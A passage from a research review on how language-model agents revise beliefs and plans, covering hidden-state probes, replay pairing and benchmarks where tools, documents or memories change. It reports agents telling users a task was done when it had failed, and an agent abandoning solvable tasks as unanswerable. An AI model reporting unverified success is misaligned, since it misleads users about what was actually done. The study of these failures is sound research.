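Sobotka and colleagues also measured how far beliefs moved in games they had not selected for failure. Suppose one type of opponent plays action A 80% of the time and another type plays it 40% of the time. Seeing action A should double the odds of the first type, which adds ln 2 (about 0.69) to the log odds. A model whose belief moves by 0.35 has made half of the correct update. In Llama 3.1 70B, the beliefs in the hidden states moved by about the right amount in early rounds and too little in later rounds. Across the repeated games, the correlation between actual and correct updates fell to less than half its initial value by round 10.

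This is better evidence that updating weakens over a long interaction. However, these opponents never changed type, so the models had to become more confident about a fixed fact, which is easier than giving up an outdated belief.

Models can also overreact to new data, so belief inertia is not a general feature of language models. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) had models search for the best candidate among many combinations, and used another model to extract the beliefs they stated in their reasoning. New data moved these beliefs further than it should have, and the first update overwrote most of the models' prior beliefs.

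### Correct values and wrong actions

An agent can fail even when its beliefs are right. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states contain the value of each available action, or how good its consequences are likely to be. In one environment, the agent crosses a five-by-five grid with hidden obstacles. It observes only neighbouring cells, but the prompt always includes an up-to-date map of everything it has seen, so it does not need to remember the obstacles. The value of a move depends on how many steps would remain to the goal after it, based on the known map. In WebShop, the researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product by running the model 40 times from that point and averaging the rewards.

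Linear probes were trained on hidden states from before the model wrote anything. In 34–58% of grid states, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2% of states. In WebShop, the probe ranked the better of two products higher while the model chose the worse one in 40–44% of cases, and the reverse happened in 8–13%.

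The agent alternated between two moves for a stretch in 81% of grid runs with Qwen2.5-7B, 42% with Qwen2.5-32B and 33% with GPT-OSS-20B. This looks like plan thrashing. Lost memory cannot explain it, because the map was in the prompt.

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Luo and colleagues trained their probes on correct values, so a probe may combine separate facts into a ranking that the model does not form. The probes did well even when an obstacle forced a detour, which suggests that the hidden states contain more than the straight-line direction to the goal. But when they pushed the hidden states along the probe's direction, the model's choices changed little and inconsistently.

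A second intervention worked better. The researchers learned how hidden states change when a cell on the map switches from free to blocked, and used those changes to favour the move the probe scored highest. Success on the grid rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. The controller also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the grid with the probe's highest-scoring valid move, which may account for part of the gain.

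Sobotka and colleagues found a similar gap in their repeated games. If the models had chosen the best response to the beliefs in their hidden states, they would have earned more in about 95% of games.

Other mistakes do seem to result from wrong beliefs. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded a map of the whole grid from the hidden states of GPT-OSS-20B, which could see every cell. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. Some would match by chance, because there are only four possible moves. The decoded map is also an imperfect guide to what the model uses, since about 87% of the model's moves were optimal in the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map.

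Arghal and colleagues then tried to decode the agent's next ten moves. Their best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, using hidden states from the end of the reasoning. Hidden states from before the reasoning worked better for predicting five moves in a row, but the decoder got all five right only 7% of the time. That is well above the 0.1% expected from guessing, but it suggests these hidden states contain only a rough plan beyond the next move.

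The reasoning text itself affects the action much more strongly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, stopped GPT-OSS-20B at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through. Before that, the move changed several times, usually while the model's reports about its surroundings stayed the same. In 66 of 161 switches from a best move to a worse one, the model still answered all six questions about its current state correctly.

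When the researchers inserted part of the reasoning from a different decision, the model gave the move from that decision a probability of 0.60–0.67, and gave the move it had originally made in the current grid only 0.13–0.17. Targeted changes to the hidden states produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than random changes of the same size. These prompts contained no earlier steps, so the results concern a single decision. They show that text the model has just read as its own reasoning can override a fully visible grid.

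### Replay pairing

Instead of looking for a plan in the hidden states, one can remove the plan from the history and measure what changes. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, call their version replay pairing. In ALFWorld, they asked an agent to write a step-by-step plan before its second action and then let it continue. They replayed the same actions, thoughts and observations to the model without the request for a plan and the answer. Just before each action, they compared the hidden state h_A, from the history with the plan, with h_B, from the history without it:

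contrast = 1 − cos(h_A, h_B).

The cosine compares the directions of the two lists of numbers. The contrast is 0 if the lists point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The two histories are identical before the plan, and the contrast there was practically zero.

| Model | First action after the plan | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, 80 tasks | 0.453 | 0.110 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 20 tasks | 0.382 | 0.068 |

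In the larger model, the contrast fell to about a quarter in one step. In an exploratory test of Qwen3-32B on 15 tasks, the contrast instead grew, reaching about 0.13 by the last actions measured. The Qwen3 runs were also longer, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows that the contrast does not fall in every model.

The fall in Llama could occur even if the model had not forgotten its plan. At the first action, one history ends with a long exchange about planning and the other with an ordinary observation, so they differ in length and in the kind of text that comes last, as well as in content. One step later, both end with the same thought, action and observation, so the hidden states at the end should become more similar whatever the earlier exchange was about. A control with an equally long exchange on another subject would show how much of the contrast comes from the plan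 itself.

Parts of the plan can also remain in the history that was supposed to lack it, because the replay includes later thoughts that the agent wrote with the plan in view. For example, one of those thoughts may repeat "next, heat the mug". This problem is worse with models that write long reasoning. Mehta and Datta tried deleting earlier reasoning from only the version without the plan, but the two histories then differed even before the plan appeared.

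The contrast is also weak evidence about behaviour, because the researchers discarded what the model wrote in the replay without the plan. In 31 runs that another model judged to have departed from the plan, the contrast dropped below 0.05 an average of 4.5 steps before the first departure. But if the contrast falls early in most runs, the drop would come before most departures even if the two were unrelated.

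A companion paper, *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026), tested whether repeated runs had settled into the same course. Mehta and Datta had Llama-3.1-70B answer each of 100 research questions ten times and compared the hidden states at the fourth step. Runs with more similar hidden states also varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35), but the association nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for how similar the retrieved text was. The hidden states were about as similar for questions that the agent consistently got wrong as for those it got right, so their similarity may show that an agent has settled, but not that it settled too early.

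### Deleting the history but keeping the plan

A low contrast might suggest that software can safely delete the plan. Mehta and Datta tested deletion separately, again with Llama-3.1-70B in ALFWorld, in 150 runs for each version:

| What the agent keeps | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
| Instructions and the last four messages | 22.0% |
| The same, plus the exchange that stated the plan | 20.7% |
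| The same as the second row, plus occasional reminders of the plan | 24.7% |

Keeping the plan recovered none of the loss. This makes sense for a household search, because a plan written near the start does not record which cabinets the agent has since opened or which steps it has finished. The deletion removed those observations too, so the large drop does not measure the plan's value. The differences among the three shortened histories are small, and Mehta and Datta no longer have the results for individual tasks, so they could not calculate the uncertainty in those differences.

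In another test on 30 tasks, they put the plan back into the agent's prompt, either at every step or when a probe suggested that the plan's influence had faded. With either kind of reminder, the number of tasks solved differed by at most one from the number solved without reminders. As in Oota and colleagues' experiments, having a written plan in context made little difference to success.

### Fading plans and persistent beliefs

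The influence of a plan falls to a quarter in one step, yet a wrong belief persists after an observation that contradicts it. The samples partly explain this apparent conflict, since Mehta and Datta averaged over all the tasks, whereas Wang and colleagues chose cases of failure. The time spans are also similar, because Wang and colleagues showed only that the belief outlasted one observation and did not measure how much longer it would have lasted.

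The two measures can also disagree, because replay pairing measures only what one passage adds to the rest of the history, while the belief question picks up a belief from any source. Suppose an agent plans to fetch a mug from the table, and two later thoughts repeat that the mug is there. Deleting the plan would change little, because the thoughts still supply the same information. The contrast would therefore be low, even though the agent would still answer that the mug is on the table. Past actions can have the same effect without restating the mug's location. If the agent has just walked to the table, the history suggests that it expects to find the mug there, and models tend to continue the pattern of their earlier replies.

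*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) provides more direct evidence that an agent's own notes can make it keep an old belief. The agent has to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. It is occasionally told that a particular file's lock has been switched, but not whether the file is now locked. It can always work this out from the history, which contains each file's original lock state and every switch.

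The researchers took histories in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and continued each one with and without a message that the file's lock had just switched. After the switch, moving the file was an error. When Qwen3-8B had to act without reasoning first, it moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases if its earlier notes were in the history, and in 10 of 75 if the software had removed them. The commands and observations were the same with and without the notes, so the notes caused the difference.

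The same notes helped while they were true. When a file was correctly noted as locked and nothing had changed, keeping the notes reduced wrong moves from 19 to 3. Deleting all notes would therefore remove useful facts along with stale ones.

Reasoning before the action made the agent respond more to the switch. Mouseli and Moayedi measured how far a switch changed the agent's decision to move the file, on a scale where 0 means no net response and 1 means the decision always changed in the right direction. With notes in the history, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.07 without reasoning to 0.33 with it, and Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 0.11 to 0.31. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, the same file's lock had also switched earlier, and the model may have confused the two announcements. Numbering the announcements halved the errors in a repeat of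 the test.

These results fit the idea that the content of a plan or belief can outlast the influence of the passage that first stated it. They do not show this for Mehta and Datta's agents, because the models and tasks differ and Qwen3's contrast did not fade. Asking a model about its beliefs may also fail to reveal what drives its actions. In the file task, Qwen3-8B's answers about a lock favoured the outdated value, but its answers and actions depended on different parts of the prompt.

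A better test would use the same runs for both measurements. It would replace every restatement of the plan with unrelated text of the same length, then add an observation that makes the plan wrong. If the answer to the belief question and the next action still followed the old plan, past actions would be the likely cause. If both followed the new observation, the restatements would have been causing the agent to keep the old plan. Without such a test, a low contrast does not justify assuming that a stale plan has stopped affecting the agent's actions.

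## Tests in which the tools change

To test how an agent responds to change, researchers let it form a plan or habit, alter something in its environment and record what it does next. Software tools suit these tests well because a researcher can rename a tool, reverse the meaning of a number or make a service fail without changing anything else.

### How researchers build such a test

The researcher has to decide how the agent can learn that a tool has changed. A message may announce the change, or it may be visible in something the agent receives anyway, such as a tool description that lists a new field name. The change may also be silent, so that the agent discovers it only by checking. An agent that keeps to its old plan has ignored evidence if the change was announced, but may not have had any if the change was silent.

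The test also needs a matched case in which nothing changes, because an agent that constantly switches tools would otherwise seem to adapt well. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) includes this comparison in the run. The agent schedules meetings with three groups of tools that do the same job, but only one group works at a time. After 40 turns, the software saves the session and continues it in three copies. In one copy, the same group keeps working. In another, it is replaced by a group that worked earlier in the session, and in the third, by a group that has never worked. All three copies start from the same history, so any difference between them comes from the change or from chance. The agent isn't told about the change, but a call to a group that doesn't work returns a bare failure message.

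### Scoring a 20-step run

A hypothetical run shows what to count. An agent follows a 20-step plan, and just before step 8 a change makes the plan wrong. Steps 8 and 9 return nothing unusual. The result of step 10 contradicts the plan, but the agent keeps following the plan until it starts a new one at step 15.

| Actions | Situation | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | The plan fits the environment | – |
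| 8–10 | The plan is stale, and the agent has no evidence of this | 3 unavoidable stale actions |
| 11–14 | The agent has the evidence and follows the old plan | 4 avoidable stale actions |
| 15–20 | The agent follows a new plan | – |

If c is the first action after the change, e the action whose result first contradicts the plan, and r the first action of the new plan, then

unavoidable = e − c + 1 = 3, and avoidable = r − e − 1 = 4.

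Counting all seven actions would penalize the agent for three it had no reason to question. Those three are unavoidable only in the sense that nothing the agent had seen called for a different action. The agent could have checked sooner, and its designer may want it to do so if action 9 deletes files.

The control continues the same run from step 8 without the change. Suppose the agent switches to another plan at step 12 and back at step 16, although it has seen no reason for either switch. These switches count as two false alarms in 13 steps. If false alarms aren't counted, a careless agent can look better than a careful one. An agent that switches plans at random with a probability of 25% at each step would follow the old plan for only about three avoidable actions on average, fewer than the agent in the table. In the control, however, it would average about three false alarms (13 × 0.25).

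The count is separate from whether the agent finishes the task. The agent in the table may still succeed by step 20, and an agent that reacts at once may fail because its new plan is bad. The count also depends on the agent receiving a contradicting result. If a tool accepts an outdated request and reports success, the agent won't see a contradicting result unless it looks for one, so the researcher has to record whether it looked.

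### Persistence and hedging

Ye's results show why the control matters. The table compares copies in which the same group kept working with copies in which a group that had never worked before took over, using averages over 16 runs per model.

| Model | Turns completed: no change | Turns completed: new group | Calls to the working group: no change | Calls to the working group: new group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
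| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 52% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% | 86% | 40% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 40% | 17% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 70% | 23% |

GPT-5.5 sent half of its calls to the working group of tools when nothing had changed, and a quarter after the change. The low share after the change partly reflects its habit of calling several groups in the same turn, not just continued use of tools that had stopped working. This habit wastes calls, but because one of the groups usually works, it also protects the agent from changes it hasn't detected.

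DeepSeek-V4-Pro more often settled on one group early and stayed with it. Some of its runs had never settled on the working group before the change, and Ye points out that such runs do not show persistence in an outdated habit, since the agent had not formed that habit.

Ye then told the agents to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. The overall score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, while the other two models' scores barely changed. The two stronger models could evidently follow a good switching rule but did not adopt one without being told to. Part of GPT-5.5's gain must come from dropping its extra calls, since it was already completing most turns before the instruction.

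### Experience with an earlier version of a service

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests services that accept an outdated request and confirm it as usual, so the agent gets no error to warn it that something is wrong. In one example, an agent schedules an event and enters the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renames the field "guests", and the tool description the agent receives with its next request lists the new name. The agent writes "attendees" again. The service ignores the unknown field, stores an event without participants and confirms the request, and the agent tells the user that it has scheduled the event.

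The researchers built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. A field may have a new name, or a number may keep its range and change its meaning, so that priority 1 is the highest in one version and the lowest in the other. Before the final task, the agent has one of three backgrounds:

- No experience: it has not done an earlier task.
- Valid experience: it has completed a similar task on the same version.
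- Out-of-date experience: it has completed a similar task on the other version.

Valid experience is the control condition, in which the tools do not change. The agents did the earlier task themselves, and a run counted only if they had done it correctly. The final tasks were the same for all three backgrounds, and the researchers ran each change in both directions, so neither version was harder overall. The agents could always search the current documentation and read back what the service had stored.

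The table shows average success for six models: Qwen3.8-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inkling, MiniMax-M3 and Muse-Glimmer-30B.

| Where the agent could learn of the change | No experience | Valid | Out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only by reading back the result (incomplete documentation) | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Documentation explains the number's new meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Documentation gives the new field or value | 100% | 100% | 26% |
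| Tool description lists the new field or value | 100% | 100% | 49% |

When the documentation was incomplete, the agent could look up, for example, that a priority is a number from 1 to 4, but not whether 1 or 4 is the highest. Agents without experience guessed according to common conventions. They succeeded in every run where January was month 1 and in 40% of runs where it was month 0. Agents with valid experience didn't have to guess. Agents with out-of-date experience had a success rate 40 points lower than agents with none.

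The request for the earlier task had stated the rule outright, for example that priority 4 is the highest. Reusing a rule from the user is reasonable if nothing suggests that it has changed, and the experienced agents did so in every first write. That first outdated write was unavoidable, in the sense used for the worked run. The fall to 23% therefore mainly measures how seldom agents check what they have done. It is also an average over very different models. Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded in 93% of these runs, GLM-5.3-Flash in 40%, and the other four in at most 2%.

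The last row of the table is better evidence that agents disregard a change they can see. The new field name was in the tool description, and agents without experience used it, but experienced agents still failed half the time.

### Lookups, read-backs and reports of success

Out-of-date experience made agents much less likely to search the documentation. When only the documentation gave the field names, agents without experience searched it before their first write in every run, while agents with out-of-date experience did so in 1% of runs. When a number's meaning had changed and the documentation explained it, the rates were 70% without experience and zero with out-of-date experience.

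Valid experience had the same effect, so the agents were not distinguishing reliable memories from unreliable ones. Xu and colleagues also searched the text that agents wrote before acting and found references to the earlier task in 24% of runs with valid experience and 25% with outdated experience. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the tool description no longer listed a field and used it anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

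Whether an agent read back the stored result predicted almost perfectly whether it succeeded. In runs where the tool's fields were fully described and the first write was outdated, agents that read back the result corrected it in 94 of 97 cases, while agents that didn't failed in 183 of 184. Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded because it read back the result after every write. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 and Inkling never did so in these runs.

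Almost all the failures would have misled a user. With complete documentation, the agent reported that it had done the task in 347 of the 348 failed runs with out-of-date experience. With incomplete documentation, it did so in 92% of them. These reports were false, but not deliberately so, because the agents had received a confirmation.

### Notes, skills and repeated practice

Many agents keep their experience in notes rather than in one long conversation. To test these agents, Xu and colleagues made the final task depend on information from the earlier one. For example, the user might first call two people "my review panel" and later ask for a meeting with the panel. Agents that had not seen the earlier task succeeded in only 3–10% of cases.

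| Where the experience is stored | Valid | Out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100% | 47% |
| Memory file that the agent wrote | 99% | 72% |
| Three best-matching notes from that file | 96% | 76% |
| Reusable script with a note | 91% | 61% |

Agents with out-of-date experience did much better here than agents with none, because they needed the information in it. They nearly always named the right people but often put them in the wrong field. Between 60% and 73% of the memory files contained the old field or value along with the useful facts.

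Notes did less damage than a conversation, possibly because agents with notes searched the documentation more often, in 24–34% of runs compared with 2%. The smaller effect also fits the finding that models imitate their own earlier replies, since a note usually leaves out the exact tool call.

Success after a tool change fell as the number of earlier tasks in the conversation grew, from 46% with one task to 33% with three and 26% with ten. When the earlier experience was still valid, success stayed at 97% or higher, so the longer conversation alone did not cause the drop.

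### Warnings and instructions

The researchers also added information or instructions to the runs with out-of-date experience. The table shows the results with complete documentation.

| Addition | Success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 4.0 |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | 3.9 |
| Instruction to read the documentation, in the general instructions | 29% | 4.0 |
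| The same instruction, in the final request | 99% | 3.7 |
| The documentation itself, in the final request | 99% | 2.9 |
| Every write returns the stored object | 79% | 4.6 |
| Instruction to check the result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 |

A notice that the service had been updated hardly helped, even though it told agents where to find the details. The position of an instruction mattered far more. When the general instructions told agents to read the documentation before writing, 98% did so in the earlier task but only 4% did in the final one. They may have thought that reading the old documentation was enough. One agent wrote that it already knew the format from its previous search.

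Reading the documentation cannot help if the answer isn't there. With incomplete documentation, the instruction in the final request made every agent search, but success rose only from 23% to 25%. Checking the result raised success to 69%, but took 10.6 model calls per task, compared with 3.1 for agents with valid experience. When nothing had changed and the agents' experience was still valid, the instruction to read the documentation raised the number of calls from 2.9 to 3.6 and the amount of text the model read by 40%, without improving success.

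Even when every write returned the stored object, 77 runs failed. In 59 of them, the returned object plainly showed the wrong state, for instance an event with an empty list of participants, but the agent did not write again.

### Histories that researchers write

Many studies of memory give the agent a history that a researcher has written. Xu and colleagues compared such histories with the agents' own on the same tasks:

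| Earlier task | Success after the change | Agent reads back its first write |
|---|---|---|
| Agent did it | 46% | 30% |
| Researcher wrote it, with a read-back | 88% | 84% |
| Researcher wrote it, without a read-back | 58% | 17% |

A careful researcher is likely to write a history in which the agent makes a call, then checks and confirms the result. The model then copies the check along with the call. With this history, the gap between valid and out-of-date experience was 11 points, compared with 54 after the agents' own work, so a test that used the written history would miss about four-fifths of the gap.

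When the written history did not include the read-back, agents checked less often than after their own work but still succeeded more often, so copying the check does not explain the whole effect. More of them must have used the current interface in their first write, and the experiment does not show why.

The services in these tests are small, each change affects one detail, and the agents ran in a simple loop with no built-in planning or checking steps. Three of the models are "Flash" versions, built to be fast and cheap. Larger models might check more often, but the contrast between Qwen3.8-Flash and the others suggests that the habit of checking matters at least as much as general ability.

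### Names that move from one tool to another

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent 28 tools with uninformative names such as "fn_efc8", so the agent has to discover what each tool does by trying it. Each episode has five tasks, with up to 100 actions per task. In the "drift" condition, seven of the 28 names move to different tools after each task. The agent is not told about this, but each tool keeps its own style of output, so an agent that has seen a tool before can recognise it under a new name.

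The headline result is a fall in completed episodes from 93% to 3%. Most of that fall has nothing to do with outdated knowledge, as the averages over 15 models show:

| Condition | Episodes completed |
|---|---|
| Normal tool names | 93% |
| Hidden names | 32% |
| Hidden names that also move | 23% |
| Hidden names, with random timeouts | 26% |
| Hidden names, with a time limit on some sequences | 19% |
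| All of these together | 3% |

Hiding the names accounts for 61 of the 90 points. Moving them lowers the average further, from 32% to 23%, but that average includes many models that could hardly use the hidden tools.

A more direct measure is the number of stale calls, in which an agent uses a name that no longer runs the same tool as before.

| Model | Drift episodes completed | Stale calls per task |
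|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 2.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 2.75 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90% | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35% | 2.38 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 25% | 3.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0.02 |

Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 drift episodes but still made stale calls, and its actions per episode rose from 116 to 194. A test that recorded only success would have missed this effect of drift. GPT-5.4 Mini made almost no stale calls because it solved nothing and quit early, so it had little knowledge that could go out of date.

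Even an agent with a perfect memory has to call a moved name once to discover that it has moved. Each task needs four tools and a quarter of the names move, so such an agent would still make about one stale call per task on average. The reported averages are hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 5's total of 70 stale calls, at 2.33 per task, implies 30 tasks, but it completed 80 tasks after a change. The averages probably cover only some of the tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

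Other stale calls were plainly avoidable. In one run, Qwen 3.6 27B was using a tool to search for files when the tool's name changed. Calls to the old name returned empty results. The model reasoned that the file's name might follow a different pattern and kept making the same call with small variations.

### Recovering a moved tool

Toh and colleagues also asked whether agents use what they remember to find a tool that has moved. Suppose name A used to run a file search, B a network test and C a clock. After the change, A runs the clock, B the file search and C the network test. An agent trying to search for a file calls A and gets the clock. It remembers that the clock used to be at C, so C must now run something else, and it calls C next. That runs the network test, which used to be at B, so the agent calls B and finds the file search after two extra calls.

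In the benchmark, the seven names always move in a single circle, so this method takes at most six extra calls. The chance that at least one of a task's four tools has moved is

1 − C(21,4) / C(28,4) ≈ 0.708,

where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four tools from n. The expected cost is therefore 0.708 × 6, or about 4.25 extra calls per task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro used 5.6 times as many extra actions and Claude Sonnet 5 used 7.5 times as many. After finding a changed name, Gemini tried the next name in the chain within three actions in 11.0% of cases, no more often than if it had picked at random from the names available to it. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5 was 14.1%, slightly above the 10.6% expected from random picks.

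The comparison is somewhat harsh because the ideal figure is for an agent that has identified all 28 tools before the first change, and the models had successfully used only 21 or 22 by the end of the first task. The chance rate avoids this problem because it covers only names the model had already mapped. These agents remembered many of the old names but did not draw the conclusions that would have made the memory useful.

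More reasoning raised agents' success rates without changing their method. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of drift episodes at a low reasoning setting and 90% at a high one. Claude Sonnet 5's completion rate rose from 60% to 100%, but it followed the chain about as often at either setting. Giving agents a table of notes about the tools cut stale calls from 3.67 to 2.05 per task for Qwen 3.6 27B but raised them from 2.38 to 2.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because the notes themselves went out of date.

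The random timeouts test the opposite mistake, which is dropping a correct belief because of a temporary fault. They affect 15% of valid calls. Claude Sonnet 5 immediately repeated 72% of the calls that timed out, while the small model GPT-OSS 20B never did. GPT-5.4 eventually retried 44% of failed calls when names could also move, compared with 59% when they could not. A failure is harder to interpret when the tool may have changed, and a rule of dropping a tool after every failure would do badly here.

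### Documents that change after the agent reads them

A stale observation need not involve a tool's interface. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, call an observation stale if it remains in the history but differs from what the agent would get by reading the same source now:

stale(o_i, j) if o_i is in the history at step j and o_i ≠ read_j(R),

where o_i is the result of reading source R at an earlier step i. This is simple to check for a file, though it counts any difference, including one that doesn't matter to the task.

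One test gave agents 40 questions that require facts from several documents. The software alters a sentence that the agent needs, then restores the original after the agent has read the altered version. The correct answer is the one in the restored document. Pakhomov and colleagues did the reverse in their first experiment, editing the record and leaving the environment unchanged.

| Correct answers out of 40 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
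|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the documents | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Change without notice | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Alert that the file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Agent must view the differences before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |

Without a notice, an agent that has read a document has little reason to read it again, so most of the errors in that row are unavoidable in the sense used in the worked run. Some of the correct answers may even come from training, because the questions are based on Wikipedia. The results with alerts are more informative. After an alert, GLM 5.2 answered correctly in 17 of the 18 cases in which it read the file again, but in only 6 of the 22 in which it did not. The model could use the new text once it had read it, but it often failed to reopen the file when told that it had changed.

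The researchers' own system, Concord, updates or removes the old text in the history. With it, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly. In this test, the software made the change itself, so it did not have to detect it. Concord does not change any plan or summary that the agent based on the old text, so an agent could have a current observation next to a stale plan.

### Blocked and broken tools

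Two larger benchmarks test whether an agent can find another way when a tool fails. They test replanning more than stale memory, because the tool is already failing when the agent first encounters it.

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can answer questions about a shop by searching a library of 1,665 tools and chaining at least five of them. The benchmark can replace a necessary tool with one that returns an explicit error, one that returns a wrong value without an error message, or one that performs a similar but different task. At least one route to the answer always remains.

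GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks when nothing was blocked, about 30% when one route remained, and 11.4% when that route was the longest one. The last figure overstates how much difficulty replanning causes, since longer tasks are harder even when nothing is blocked. The comparison between kinds of failure is better controlled, because the same tools fail each time. In that comparison, silent failures reduced accuracy most for all four models.

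The agents' next steps suggest why. After an explicit error, no agent used the returned message as an input to a later call, but after a silent failure, agents passed the false value on to another tool in 42% of cases. Some of these values were absurd, such as "tuna" for a refund's status. GPT-5.4 also often made the opposite mistake of giving up. With tools blocked, 81% of its analysed failures ended with a statement that it couldn't find the answer, although the instructions stated that every task was solvable.

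*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests which action a model chooses next after a tool fails. In each of 300 cases, the history ends with a faulty result from an important tool, and a suitable substitute is available. Gemini 3 Pro chose the substitute in 78% of cases, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 76%. GPT-4o did so in only 42%, and in 46% it used some other tool for a different action. Gemini 2.5 Flash retried the broken tool in 24% of cases.

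These results look better than those from longer tests, partly because the error is the last thing in the history and the model only has to react to it. The scoring ranks replacement as the best response, but one retry can be sensible if the fault may be temporary. Sun and colleagues used another model to expand many of their histories, so the tested models were not continuing their own work. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that continuing work that isn't their own can make agents look more careful than they are.

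### Knowing that a memory is outdated and acting on it

The most detailed test of that distinction involves an assistant's memories of its user. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without mentioning it. A user says that they cycle to work every day, and months later that they have broken a leg. The researchers placed the two conversations among many unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens, and asked three separate questions:

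- Direct: does the user still commute by bicycle?
- False premise: since the user cycles every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bicycle?
- Practical: can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

In half of the scenarios, the two remarks concern the same fact, such as where the user lives. In the other half, as with the broken leg, a change in one fact affects another. The table gives the share of correct answers for each kind of scenario.

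| Model | Conflict | Direct | False premise | Practical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same fact | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Linked facts | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Same fact | 76% | 4% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Linked facts | 42% | 3.5% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | Same fact | 35% | 2% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | Linked facts | 9% | 2% | 17% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average of the models without a special memory system, at 55.2%. It could usually identify outdated facts, but it was less likely to account for the change when the question didn't mention it. Similarly, the household agent walks to the table even when it has the mug's correct location.

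The false-premise results are harder to interpret because the question restates the old fact and is the most recent text in the prompt. A model that accepts the old fact may be following the latest statement rather than relying on an old memory. Some of the conflicts are also open to doubt. In one, a user finds a desert scorpion in their boot, and the assistant is supposed to conclude that the user has moved away from Portland, but the user might be travelling. All 400 scenarios contain a conflict, so a system that treated every old memory as outdated would lose no points for false alarms.

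Separate memory software did not solve the problem. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of five existing systems they tested, which stores facts from conversations and retrieves those that seem relevant. For the direct questions, it retrieved the new evidence in 77.5% of cases, but the answer was still wrong in 56% of those. The trouble began when LightMem stored the new remark. It compared the new remark with the old one in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those old remarks as needing an update. Both then stayed in memory, and for direct questions the old one ranked first in 88% of searches.

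## Tests on household simulators and robots

A robot has to see changes that a software agent can read about in the result of a tool call. If somebody has drunk from a mug since the robot last looked, the only sign may be a brown ring inside it. A robot's actions also take time, so instructions can arrive and objects can move while its arm is still moving. Some actions cannot be undone. An agent in ALFWorld that tries to take a missing mug reads "Nothing happens" and can try again, but a robot that lets go of a mug beside a shelf instead of on it breaks the mug.

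### Revising a plan from images

*AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can revise its plan based on what it sees. Its 108 tasks take place in a 3D household simulator, where one instruction can require different steps depending on the state of the room. For example, an agent has to drink coffee from a mug, then wash the mug and put it away. It may plan to carry the mug straight to the coffee machine, but then find that the mug is dirty, and later that the sink is full of other objects.

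The agent receives an image from before its last action and one from after it. It also gets a list of its past actions, each marked as a success or failure without an explanation, and the short notes it wrote at the previous step. The software handles walking and grasping. At every step, the agent writes a plan for the rest of the task. The software executes only the first action, then returns the plan to the agent with the new images.

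The table shows the success rates of seven of the nine models.

| Model | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.3% | 25.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.8% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 23.4% | 4.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.8% | 6.7% |

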